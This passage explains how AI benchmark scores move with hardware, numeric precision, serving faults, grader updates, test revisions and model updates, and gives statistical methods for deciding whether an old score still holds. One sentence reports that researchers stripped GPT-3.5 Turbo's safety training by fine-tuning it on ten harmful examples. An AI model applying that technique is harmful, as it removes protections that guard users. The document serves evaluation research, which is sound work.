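Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted one test that would work for subjects of any speed, from software that acts within microseconds to animals that need seconds. An examiner who doesn't know the subject can't choose a suitable time limit in advance. Their anytime test therefore starts with very short time limits and very easy environments, and adjusts both as it goes. The examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which should improve the longer the test runs.

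An environment here is something like a small game, in which the subject acts, sees the result and receives rewards between −1 and 1. The designers balance every environment so that random behaviour earns 0 on average. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose an environment of the current difficulty, ξ, that the subject has not yet played.
2. Let the subject play for the current time, τ, and record its average reward, r.
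3. Change the difficulty to ξ × (1 + r/2).
4. Lengthen the time to 1.5 × τ.

A reward of 0.5 makes the next environment 25% harder, and a reward of −0.5 makes it 25% easier. If the subject has used up all the environments at its level, the difficulty rises anyway. The final score is the average reward over all rounds.

Tying the difficulty to the size of the reward prevents a subject from doing very well in an easy environment, narrowly failing the next to get back to an easy one, and repeating this forever. A subject could also act quickly at random until an early reward happens to be good, and then stop. To prevent this, the test scales down the number of rewards that count according to when the subject last acted. If it acts ten times and stops 40% of the way through a trial, only its first four rewards count, and a subject that stops after one lucky action gets nothing.

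Suppose the first trial lasts one microsecond and the subject needs one second to act. After k rounds, the next trial lasts 1.5^k microseconds. That is 0.97 seconds after 34 rounds, which is slightly too short, and 1.46 seconds after 35, which is long enough for the subject to act. The 35 trials that were too short take only 2.9 seconds in total, so starting at one microsecond wastes little time.

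On a machine ten times faster, the same program needs a tenth of a second to act. Its first usable trial comes after 29 rounds, lasts 0.128 seconds and begins about 0.26 seconds into the test. The faster copy is therefore six rounds ahead. To see what this does to the score, assume that each copy earns 0 in every trial that is too short for it and 0.5 in every other trial, leaving aside the correction for early stopping:

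| Test stops after | Time elapsed | Score of slower copy | Score of faster copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 rounds | 2.9 seconds | 0 | 0.09 |
| 42 rounds | 50 seconds | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 60 rounds | 20 hours | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 74 rounds | 8 months | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The slower copy's average includes six more zero scores, which matter less as rounds accumulate. But each round takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so rounds accumulate very slowly, and the faster copy still scores 15% more after eight months. In reality, the early gap might be larger because the faster copy can act ten times as often in each trial, which gives it more chances to work out the environment, although its success also brings harder environments sooner.

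Under these assumptions, both scores would eventually approach 0.5. For a test without end, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's table of expected results lists only that a fairly slow intelligent agent, such as a human, and a very fast super-intelligent one would both score above zero. It doesn't list their scores as equal, and the agents differ in more than speed. If two agents behave identically and learn from experience, but one is several times slower, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the faster one to score higher on their timed tests. They also say that speed matters less the longer the test lasts. Neither statement settles whether two copies would eventually score the same.

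A second version of the test counts actions instead of seconds. The first trial allows one action, and later trials allow more. Two copies of a program on different machines should then get the same score, although testing the slower one takes longer. Using both versions helps with an unfamiliar subject, since one that scores badly on the timed version and well on the other is probably slow but intelligent. An examiner could also report two numbers, one for potential intelligence and one for speed. This seems better than a single score when a program moves between machines, because a reader can see which number changed.

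### Fixing the clock, fixing the computation or drawing a curve

The evaluator of an ordinary benchmark has a similar choice. She can give every machine half an hour per job, as the company did. Customers then know what they will get in half an hour on that machine, but she has to repeat the measurement each time the program moves to another one.

Alternatively, she can fix the amount of computation, for example by allowing 200,000 tokens per job with no time limit. A faster machine then has no advantage, so any remaining difference must come from the arithmetic, a fault or chance. This method suits claims about the program. It is less suitable for comparing different models, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. It also fails for tasks that happen in real time, such as driving in traffic.

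A curve of the score against the time allowed gives more information than a single score. In an invented example, an AI assistant on its old computers completes 54 jobs with 15 minutes for each, 60 with 30 minutes, 66 with an hour and 68 with two hours. If everything runs twice as fast on the new computers, the assistant can do in 30 minutes what used to take an hour. The curve therefore predicts that its score with a 30-minute limit will rise from 60 to 66, and that doubling the speed again would add only two more jobs.

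In practice, a new processor rarely speeds up everything. If the assistant spends a share f of its time on work that the new processor does r times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/r)

Suppose an assistant's 30-minute job consists of 20 minutes running the model and 10 minutes waiting for the customer's program to finish its checks. Doubling the speed of the model alone cuts the job to 20 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5. Even with an infinitely fast model, the job would still take 10 minutes, a speed-up of 3.

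Computer chess adopted the combined approach long ago. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and publishes a rating list whose entries name the machine as well as the program, so one program can have two ratings. The difference between two ratings, D, predicts the share of the points that the stronger player will win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling a program's speed raises its rating by 50 to 70 Elo points, or less if the program already has a long time to think. By the Elo formula, the faster copy would score about 57% to 60% against the slower one. Because chess games have a fixed time limit, doubling the machine's speed has much the same effect as doubling the thinking time. Rating the program at a few different speeds shows how its strength changes with speed.

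### The machine on which an agent works

An AI agent usually depends on two machines, one that runs the model and one where the agent opens files, installs software and runs programs. Changing the second machine can change the agent's score even if the model gives exactly the same answers.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports how scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of programming tasks for agents, changed with the computing resources available. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same model, scaffold and tasks at six resource levels, from a strict cap at the recommended amount to no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with the strict cap.

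The extra resources helped in two ways. Under the strict cap, 5.8% of attempts ended because of faults in the test's infrastructure, often because the system shut the task down after a brief spike in memory use. Tripling the cap reduced these failures to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, since most of the interrupted attempts were failing anyway. Above triple the cap, the score rose by almost 4 points while the failures fell by only 1.6. The agent could now install large software packages and run demanding checks that had previously been impossible.

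In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard collection of data-analysis tools. On a machine with little memory, the installation crashes before they have started writing a solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed on the same machine. The amount of memory can therefore change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

The effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, another programming test, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and setting a higher limit at which the system stops the task. The two levels should be close enough that scores at each differ by no more than chance. Anthropic also suggests being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their machines. Its staff noticed that scores seemed to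 vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model answered more slowly in heavy traffic, but they had not measured this formally.

Terminal-Bench applied the same method to time in version 4.0, released in August 2026. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely reach, so their scores depend little on speed. This is consistent with Legg and Hutter's view, but it means that buyers can't use the scores to tell which of those models would finish first. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its full run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so even a generous limit may affect one model and not another. Under the benchmark's versioning rules, testers must also rerun their trials after any change to the agent's resources. The same rule makes sense for hardware moves generally, unless the tester has shown that the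 resources don't matter.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total, even when it rounds correctly every time. Suppose it can keep only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

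A language model adds up many products for each token. Different processors divide these sums into pieces in different ways, so the rounding errors differ. The size of the errors depends on the number format. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps 23 binary digits after the leading digit. FP16 keeps 10, and BF16, a 16-bit format widely used to run language models, keeps 7. BF16 rounds 1.00012 to exactly 1.

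Most of these errors have no visible effect. But if the model's top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can reverse their order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which one run put "know" ahead of "have" by about six percentage points, while another put "have" ahead by a hundredth of a point. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may follow a different line of reasoning. Models that reason at length before answering are especially vulnerable because their longer outputs contain many more near-ties.

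Answers can also change on a single machine. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason endpoints give varying answers even at a temperature of zero. If the server receives exactly the same batch again, it produces exactly the same results. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the usual calculation for generating text doesn't depend on the order in which the processor's many parallel parts finish, although a common explanation, repeated by Yuan and colleagues, attributes the variation to that unpredictable order.

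The laboratory asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the laboratory rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were the same. On a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the makers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on this work. Such software makes answers repeatable on one machine, but it doesn't guarantee that another type of processor will give the same answers.

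### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of NVIDIA processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. At a temperature of zero, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a typical deviation in BF16 amounts to fewer than three problems. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their wording.

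Random sampling with several attempts per problem reduces the variation. With 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the largest standard deviation across set-ups in BF16 was 1.7 points, and with 64 it was under 1. Yuan and colleagues attribute this remaining variation largely to limited precision. But 16 attempts at 30 problems make only 480 answers, and chance in sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. Rounding may simply change which answers are sampled, without making the model better or worse.

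Larger benchmarks support this milder reading. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) gave 25,282 questions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA H100 processors, then changed one thing at a time. They counted "flips", questions that the model got right in one run and wrong in the other.

| Change from the first run | Flips | Change in accuracy (points) |
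|---|---|---|
| None, a plain rerun | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Older A100 processors | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| One processor instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 |
| Weights and activations in an 8-bit format (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| Cache and attention in an 8-bit format | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| Weights in a 4-bit format | 12.6% | −1.73 |

On the A100s, about 690 answers flipped, but the flips nearly cancelled out and so had little effect on the average score. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, a 2026 study of models that generate text by gradual refinement, also compares results on H100s and A100s, and its title describes the same problem. An evaluator can ignore flips that cancel if they need only an average score, but not if they have told a customer that the assistant can handle a particular job.

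The last three rows involve reduced precision, which operators often use to fit a model onto a smaller or cheaper machine. The cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, and activations are the numbers the model computes as it runs. Rounding the weights changes the program, so moving to hardware that requires rounding them changes the program too. The number of flips is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. The two 8-bit versions in the table flipped almost the same number of answers, but only one of them lost accuracy.

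Kübler and colleagues also found a case in which reduced precision caused hardly any of a model's drop in score. A 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. The same copy lost far less in a spot check with different serving software, which pointed to a bug in the first program.

### Faults on a serving platform

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Each needs its own optimised code, which a compiler translates into instructions for the chip. Even if the weights are the same on all three, the software that carries out the calculations differs, and it can fail on one platform alone. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected users in August and September 2025.

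The first was a routing error, not an arithmetic one. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how the system distributed requests, the figure reached 16% in the worst hour. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

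In the second, an incorrect setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious errors appeared in code.

The third problem began with inconsistent rounding. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, different parts of the calculation identified different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had introduced a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. That bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear when engineers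 switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic's usual benchmarks missed the problems. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient, and announced that it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve its users. A test on a developer's own machine couldn't have revealed the routing fault, no matter how many questions it included.

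### Validating a port

Programmers call moving software to a different kind of machine a port. To validate one, the evaluator has to show that nothing she cares about has become worse, and she needs access to both the old machine and the new one. (If she can reach the model only through an endpoint, she has to fall back on the methods for detecting changes from outside.) Suppose that the company wants to move its assistant from NVIDIA processors to another maker's. It could proceed as follows:

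1. **Set a tolerance before testing.** The company might accept a loss of up to 1 percentage point in the share of jobs completed. It should also decide whether its claim is about the program, the service or both.

2. **Change only the hardware, and record everything else.** That includes the number format, batch size, number of processors and software versions. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* shows how easily this goes wrong. Its saved files didn't record the software versions for every run, and in three sets of comparisons the batch size also varied, so its researchers could not attribute the differences to the factor they had meant to study.

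3. **Run the old machine against itself.** This shows how many flips to expect when nothing has changed. A port that flips 3% of the answers looks worrying if a rerun flips none and ordinary if a rerun flips 2%.

4. **Compare the calculations before the answers.** The evaluator can give both machines the same text and compare the probabilities that they assign to the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities in this way across three NVIDIA processors and Huawei's Ascend 910. She can also repeat part of the comparison in FP32. Rounding differences should almost disappear, so a large gap that remains suggests a bug. Full FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed, but Yuan and colleagues offer a method that stores the weights in 16 bits, calculates in 32 and uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

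5. **Compare scores job by job with the computation fixed.** Removing the clock limit separates the arithmetic from the speed.

6. **Restore the clock limit and test again.** The company needs this result for any promise about half-hour repairs. The two effects can interact here, because rounding may send a model down a longer line of reasoning. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same question typically varied by thousands of tokens between set-ups, which could push a job past its deadline.

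7. **Test the system that customers will use, under normal load.** The tests should run at different times of day and look for symptoms that a score can hide, such as stray characters.

For the fifth step, Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the jobs on which one machine succeeds and the other fails. Let b be the number of jobs that only the old machine completes and c the number that only the new one completes. If the port has done no harm, each of these jobs is equally likely to fall in either group, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

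Suppose the company tries 2,000 jobs and finds 60 flips, of which 38 are losses and 22 are gains. That is a net loss of 16 jobs, or 0.8 percentage points. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 38 of the 60 flips would be losses only 2.6% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of a real loss.

Now suppose that 32 of the flips are losses and 28 are gains. The test finds no significant loss, so the company should also calculate how large a loss it could have missed. With n jobs, an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence is

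(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c)/n

This comes to 0.2 + 0.64, or about 0.84 points, which is within the tolerance of 1 point, so the port passes. In the earlier case the limit is 1.44 points, so the port fails. For an agent that varies a lot between runs, the company would need more jobs, or several attempts at each, to reach the same precision.

Pooling all the jobs can hide a serious loss in one kind of work. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the largest drop on any single benchmark, adjusting for having picked that benchmark after seeing the results. The company could do the same for each programming language its customers use. To save money on repeated checks, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose results never change when the model answers them several times with a little randomness. On one large benchmark, this removed nearly half the questions and kept most of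 the flips. The remaining questions are useful for detecting a loss, but the score on them can't be compared with the original score.

If the port passes without a time limit, the company can carry over its old claims about what the program can do, within the stated tolerance. It still has to replace the figure for half-hour repairs with one measured on the new machine. If the port fails, a comparison in FP32 or with different serving software may show whether the company must fix a bug or choose between accuracy and cheaper hardware.

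## Deciding whether an old score survives an update to the program

A move to other hardware is meant to leave a program as it was, but an update is meant to change it. Suppose that the company's repair assistant has completed 800 of 1,000 jobs, and the developer of the model inside it then releases a new version. The company has been telling customers to expect 80%. It could run the whole test again, which costs money, or it could argue that the old figure still holds. (These numbers are invented.)

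Reynolds explains why the new assistant could complete fewer than 80% of such jobs even if the old one completes 80% and the developer has shown that the new model is better at programming. Even good evidence for both claims doesn't support carrying the score over unless it comes from comparable tasks and conditions. The developer may have tested short exercises with its own scaffold and no time limit, while the company promises long repairs within half an hour. Reynolds would compare the two pieces of evidence on each of the five fields in his record of a test, and ask for further evidence wherever they differ.

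### Checking that the test has not changed

If the company retests and gets a different score, the test may have changed instead of the assistant. Many tests use a language model to grade answers that have no single correct form, and developers update those graders too.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same 348 research proposals to an old and a new version of several graders. The proposals stayed the same, so any difference in the marks came from the grader or from chance. They describe a grader's mark as

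s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the grader's opinions of the proposal, such as how sound and how novel it is. The weights w determine how much each opinion counts, b is the grader's general leniency, and g turns the total into a mark. If an update changes only b, the zero point of the scale moves but the proposals stay in the same order. If it changes w, some proposals overtake others. If g becomes flat, different proposals get the same mark, so the grader loses resolution.

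They found an example of each among three pairs of open-weight graders. SD (standard deviation) measures how widely the marks spread.

| Update | Effect on marks | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond the same grader's own variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals get the same mark | 59% | 14 points |

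The Qwen update mainly shifted the average mark. Adding a constant to the old marks would correct the average but do little to correct the marks of individual proposals. The Gemma update changed the average only slightly, but it changed the order of the proposals. The new version marked weak proposals 0.80 SD lower than the old one did and strong proposals 0.43 SD higher, so no constant could convert one set of marks into the other. The new Mistral grader still read each proposal and wrote comments specific to it, but it gave nearly every proposal the same mark. It did not do this when grading code reviews.

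Zhang and Yang suggest trying a new grader on a small set of items, including some of known quality, which takes about 200 requests. The evaluator should reject the grader if more than half of its marks are identical or if it barely separates good items from bad. If the old and new graders' rankings differ more than either grader's own rankings do when it marks the items twice, she should mark everything again or keep the old grader. If only the zero point has moved, and more than 10% of items switch between pass and fail, she can convert the marks. Zhang and Yang settled on these limits after seeing much of their data, but then applied them unchanged to OpenAI's move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The rule indicated a stricter zero point, which a larger sample confirmed. Converting the marks reduced pass/fail disagreement from 33% of proposals to 19%, which is still high if anything important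 depends on a pass.

An evaluator who has saved the old assistant's answers can avoid most of this by having the same grader score both the old and new answers. That grader can be a newer version than the one used originally. The new Qwen and Gemma versions were better than their predecessors at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

Correcting the answer key can have similar effects. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) compared two programs that extract relations between people, places and things from documents, scoring the same answers against the original key and a revised one. On one measure, the first program went from leading by 3.1 points to trailing by half a point, which is effectively a tie. A revision that only renames the categories, in both the key and the answers, can't change an ordinary accuracy score, so an evaluator can ignore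 it.

### One test in two versions

Replacing the tasks is a larger change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the curve that METR fits to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

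p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, revised 53 of the old tasks and moved to different testing software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports new results for models METR had already measured. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The update also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

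METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software to find out how much the software mattered. With the new software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. When METR compared results task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, and both did better with the old software.

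In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to convert horizons between the two versions, using seven systems that METR had measured on both. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same percentage, so a single multiplier could convert them all. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. The sample is small, and Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems if the scatter stayed the same.

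Even the calculation can change. According to 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's review with the same title, correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Further changes are likely. METR said in January that it expected to revise its methods again to keep up with stronger models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Anyone who plots horizons from different versions on one chart needs to explain how the versions are linked.

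The best protection is to run the old system on the new test. Say the old assistant scored 80% on the old jobs, and the new assistant scores 78% on a new set. If the old assistant scores 74% on the new set, the new jobs are harder and the update gained four points, despite what looked like a small decline. The company can do this only if it still has the old assistant, which is a good reason to keep a snapshot until the comparison is finished.

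### Whether equal scores still mean equal ability

Even an unchanged test can measure something different after an update. Two equally good mathematicians may get different marks in an exam written in English if only one of them reads English well, because the exam is partly a language test for the other. To check for this, psychologists test for measurement invariance, which holds when people with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to.

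*Position*, a 2026 paper in which Sühr and colleagues object to giving AI systems human tests, states the condition as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the result, ξ is the ability and g is the group. F gives the probability of each possible result, and the equation says that once we know the ability, knowing the group as well makes no difference. Sühr and colleagues also write the result on a single item i as

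X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where α_i reflects how easy the item is, λ_i how strongly success on it depends on the ability, and ε_i is chance. For invariance in the strict sense, all of these have to work the same way in both groups.

After an update, the "groups" are the old version and the new one. Suppose the developer's new training data happened to include 300 of the company's test jobs, with solutions. Those jobs become easier for the new version, and success on them depends more on memory than on skill at repairing programs, so its score rises by more than its ability. Conversely, a version that has learned to ask the customer a question before starting may fail a test in which nobody answers, even though it repairs programs as well as before.

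The usual statistical methods compare many subjects from each group, but the company has only one old version and one new one. It can compare groups of jobs instead. Suppose the old version scores 80% on both the original jobs and a fresh set, while the new version scores 90% on the originals and 81% on the fresh set. The fresh jobs were no harder for the old version, so the new version probably gained about one point from ability and nine from something specific to the original jobs, most likely having seen them before. Equal gains on both sets would support comparing the old and new versions' scores, but wouldn't rule out a problem that affects both sets.

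### Changed habits and lost skills

The best-known dispute about an update's effects concerns ChatGPT. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in July 2023, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

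Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in a reply that month that all 500 numbers were prime. They tested composite numbers too, and found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on the original test even if it couldn't tell primes from composites. They argued that the update had changed GPT-4's usual answer, not its ability to identify primes, which had been poor all along.

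Chen and his co-authors then revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June figure fits the reply, since a model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this test. The March figure fits less well, and suggests that the March version could tell primes from composites to some extent. Chen and his co-authors attributed the drop partly to the June version's failure to work through the problem step by step when asked to. If that was the cause, the June version may still have been able to identify primes when a user could get it to write out its steps.

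Their coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, the June version's answers did better than the March version's.

For questions with two possible answers, an evaluator can separate a system's habit of favoring one answer from its skill by reporting how often it gives that answer when the answer is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the old version says "prime" for 95% of primes and 65% of composites, and the new version says it for 40% of primes and 10% of composites. Accuracy on primes alone falls from 95% to 40%, but the gap between the two rates is 30 points for both versions, and both score 65% on a balanced test. The new version says "prime" less often but is no worse at telling primes from composites. If the gap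 had shrunk to 5 points, a change in habit alone could not explain the results.

For other tasks, the evaluator can remove harmless formatting before grading and word the question in several ways. If an extra instruction restores the score, the update changed what the model does by default. If nothing she tries restores it, the model is more likely to have lost the ability, though she may not have found the right instruction.

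Changes of habit can still cause harm. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, if GPT-4 starts adding extra marks to its code, it breaks the product of a customer whose software feeds that code straight into another program. An old claim about the service then no longer holds, even if an old claim about the model's ability does.

### A thousand jobs before and after

Suppose the company has ruled out these problems and runs the new assistant on the same 1,000 jobs. It completes 800, as many as before. It fails 60 jobs that the old assistant completed and completes 60 that the old one failed.

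The company can't conclude from the equal totals that the two versions are equally good, because chance could hide a difference. If b is the number of jobs lost, c the number gained and n the total, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √120 / 1,000 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed change. Here that change is zero, so the interval runs from −1.8 to +1.8 points.

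An equivalence test uses this interval to decide whether two things are close enough to treat alike. The usual procedure, which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing medicines, consists of two one-sided tests. If the company's margin is two points, one test checks whether the data rule out a fall of two points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise that large. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The new assistant passes with a margin of two points and fails with a margin of one. Failing means that 1,000 jobs are too few to rule out a one-point difference, and doesn't show that the versions differ by that much.

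An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, so with a small sample an update can look safe even if it changed the score. With 100 jobs, six losses and six gains would give "no significant difference", but the interval for the change in score would extend 5.7 points either side of zero. An equivalence test requires the person who wants to keep the old score to show that any change is within a set margin, which can take a large sample. If 12% of jobs still change result between versions and the versions are equally good overall, the company needs about 10,300 jobs for an 80% chance of passing with a one-point margin.

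The company has to choose the margin before it sees the results, since almost any pair of versions will pass if the margin is wide enough. Zhang and Yang had not fixed margins in advance, so they report only how large an effect their data exclude and do not call anything equivalent. The company should also compare each new version with the one it originally tested, because small losses can add up over a chain of updates.

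The right margin depends on the claim, and it can differ for rises and falls in the score. A customer who buys repairs won't mind if the assistant improves. But in a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, a rise is the dangerous change, and an evaluator who checks only that the new version is no worse at its tasks would miss it.

Even after a convincing pass, 120 jobs, or 12% of the total, have a different result. Some of these results would have changed without the update, and the company can find out how many by running the old version twice. The other changes may matter a great deal to particular customers. Suppose 200 of the jobs are in the language Java, and the old version completed 160 of them. If all 60 losses are in Java and all the gains are elsewhere, the success rate for Java has fallen from 80% to 50%, while the total is still 800. Reynolds warns about averages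 because they can hide differences that a later claim depends on. The company could keep giving the public the 80% figure, but it would have to withdraw it for a customer who only uses Java.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and replaced parts

How much the company needs to test depends partly on what the developer did. If the developer trained a new model from scratch, the old score is only a rough guide to how the new model will perform. The two models may share a name and much of their training data but have no weights in common, so the company needs a full test to get a sound new score.

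A fine-tuned model starts from the old weights, so most of its abilities probably survive. But testing only the skill that the developer was trying to improve is a mistake, because fine-tuning can change other behavior too. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safety training, though less. If the company fine-tunes its model on repairs, it should measure repairs again in full, test a sample of its other work, and repeat any test that supports a promise such as "never deletes a file without asking".

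If the developer replaces only one part, results from testing the other parts alone still hold. For example, a score for the weights alone survives a new scaffold. But the old score for the whole assistant no longer holds, even if the new part is better on its own, because the parts may work badly together. A better search tool might return longer documents that leave less room in the model's context for the program it is repairing.

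A spot check can be enough for a modest claim. If 12% of results change, a comparison on 200 jobs has a 90% interval of about four points either way. If the company drew those jobs at random, it might then say "roughly 80%" while it waits for a larger test.

### Rules on when to test again

Regulators and AI companies face the same decision, and their rules imply different criteria of identity.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply a lineage criterion, under which a model's life begins with the large training run that builds its general abilities. It remains the same model whatever its provider does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning and compression. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights*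 (2025), a law firm's commentary, identifies one exception, a new large training run, which makes a new model.

An updated model can still need new tests even if it counts as the same model. If it poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life, so the old result doesn't carry over. However, the provider may get more time to comply if the model counts as the same one. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and Clifford Chance thinks the guidelines support extending this grace period to versions the provider modifies later.

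A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Identical weights could therefore count as an old model or a new one, depending on who did the training. This doesn't help an evaluator decide whether an old score still holds, though it may be a reasonable way to assign duties. Clifford Chance notes that earlier drafts applied the one-third rule to the original provider as well.

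The guidelines describe how the European Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

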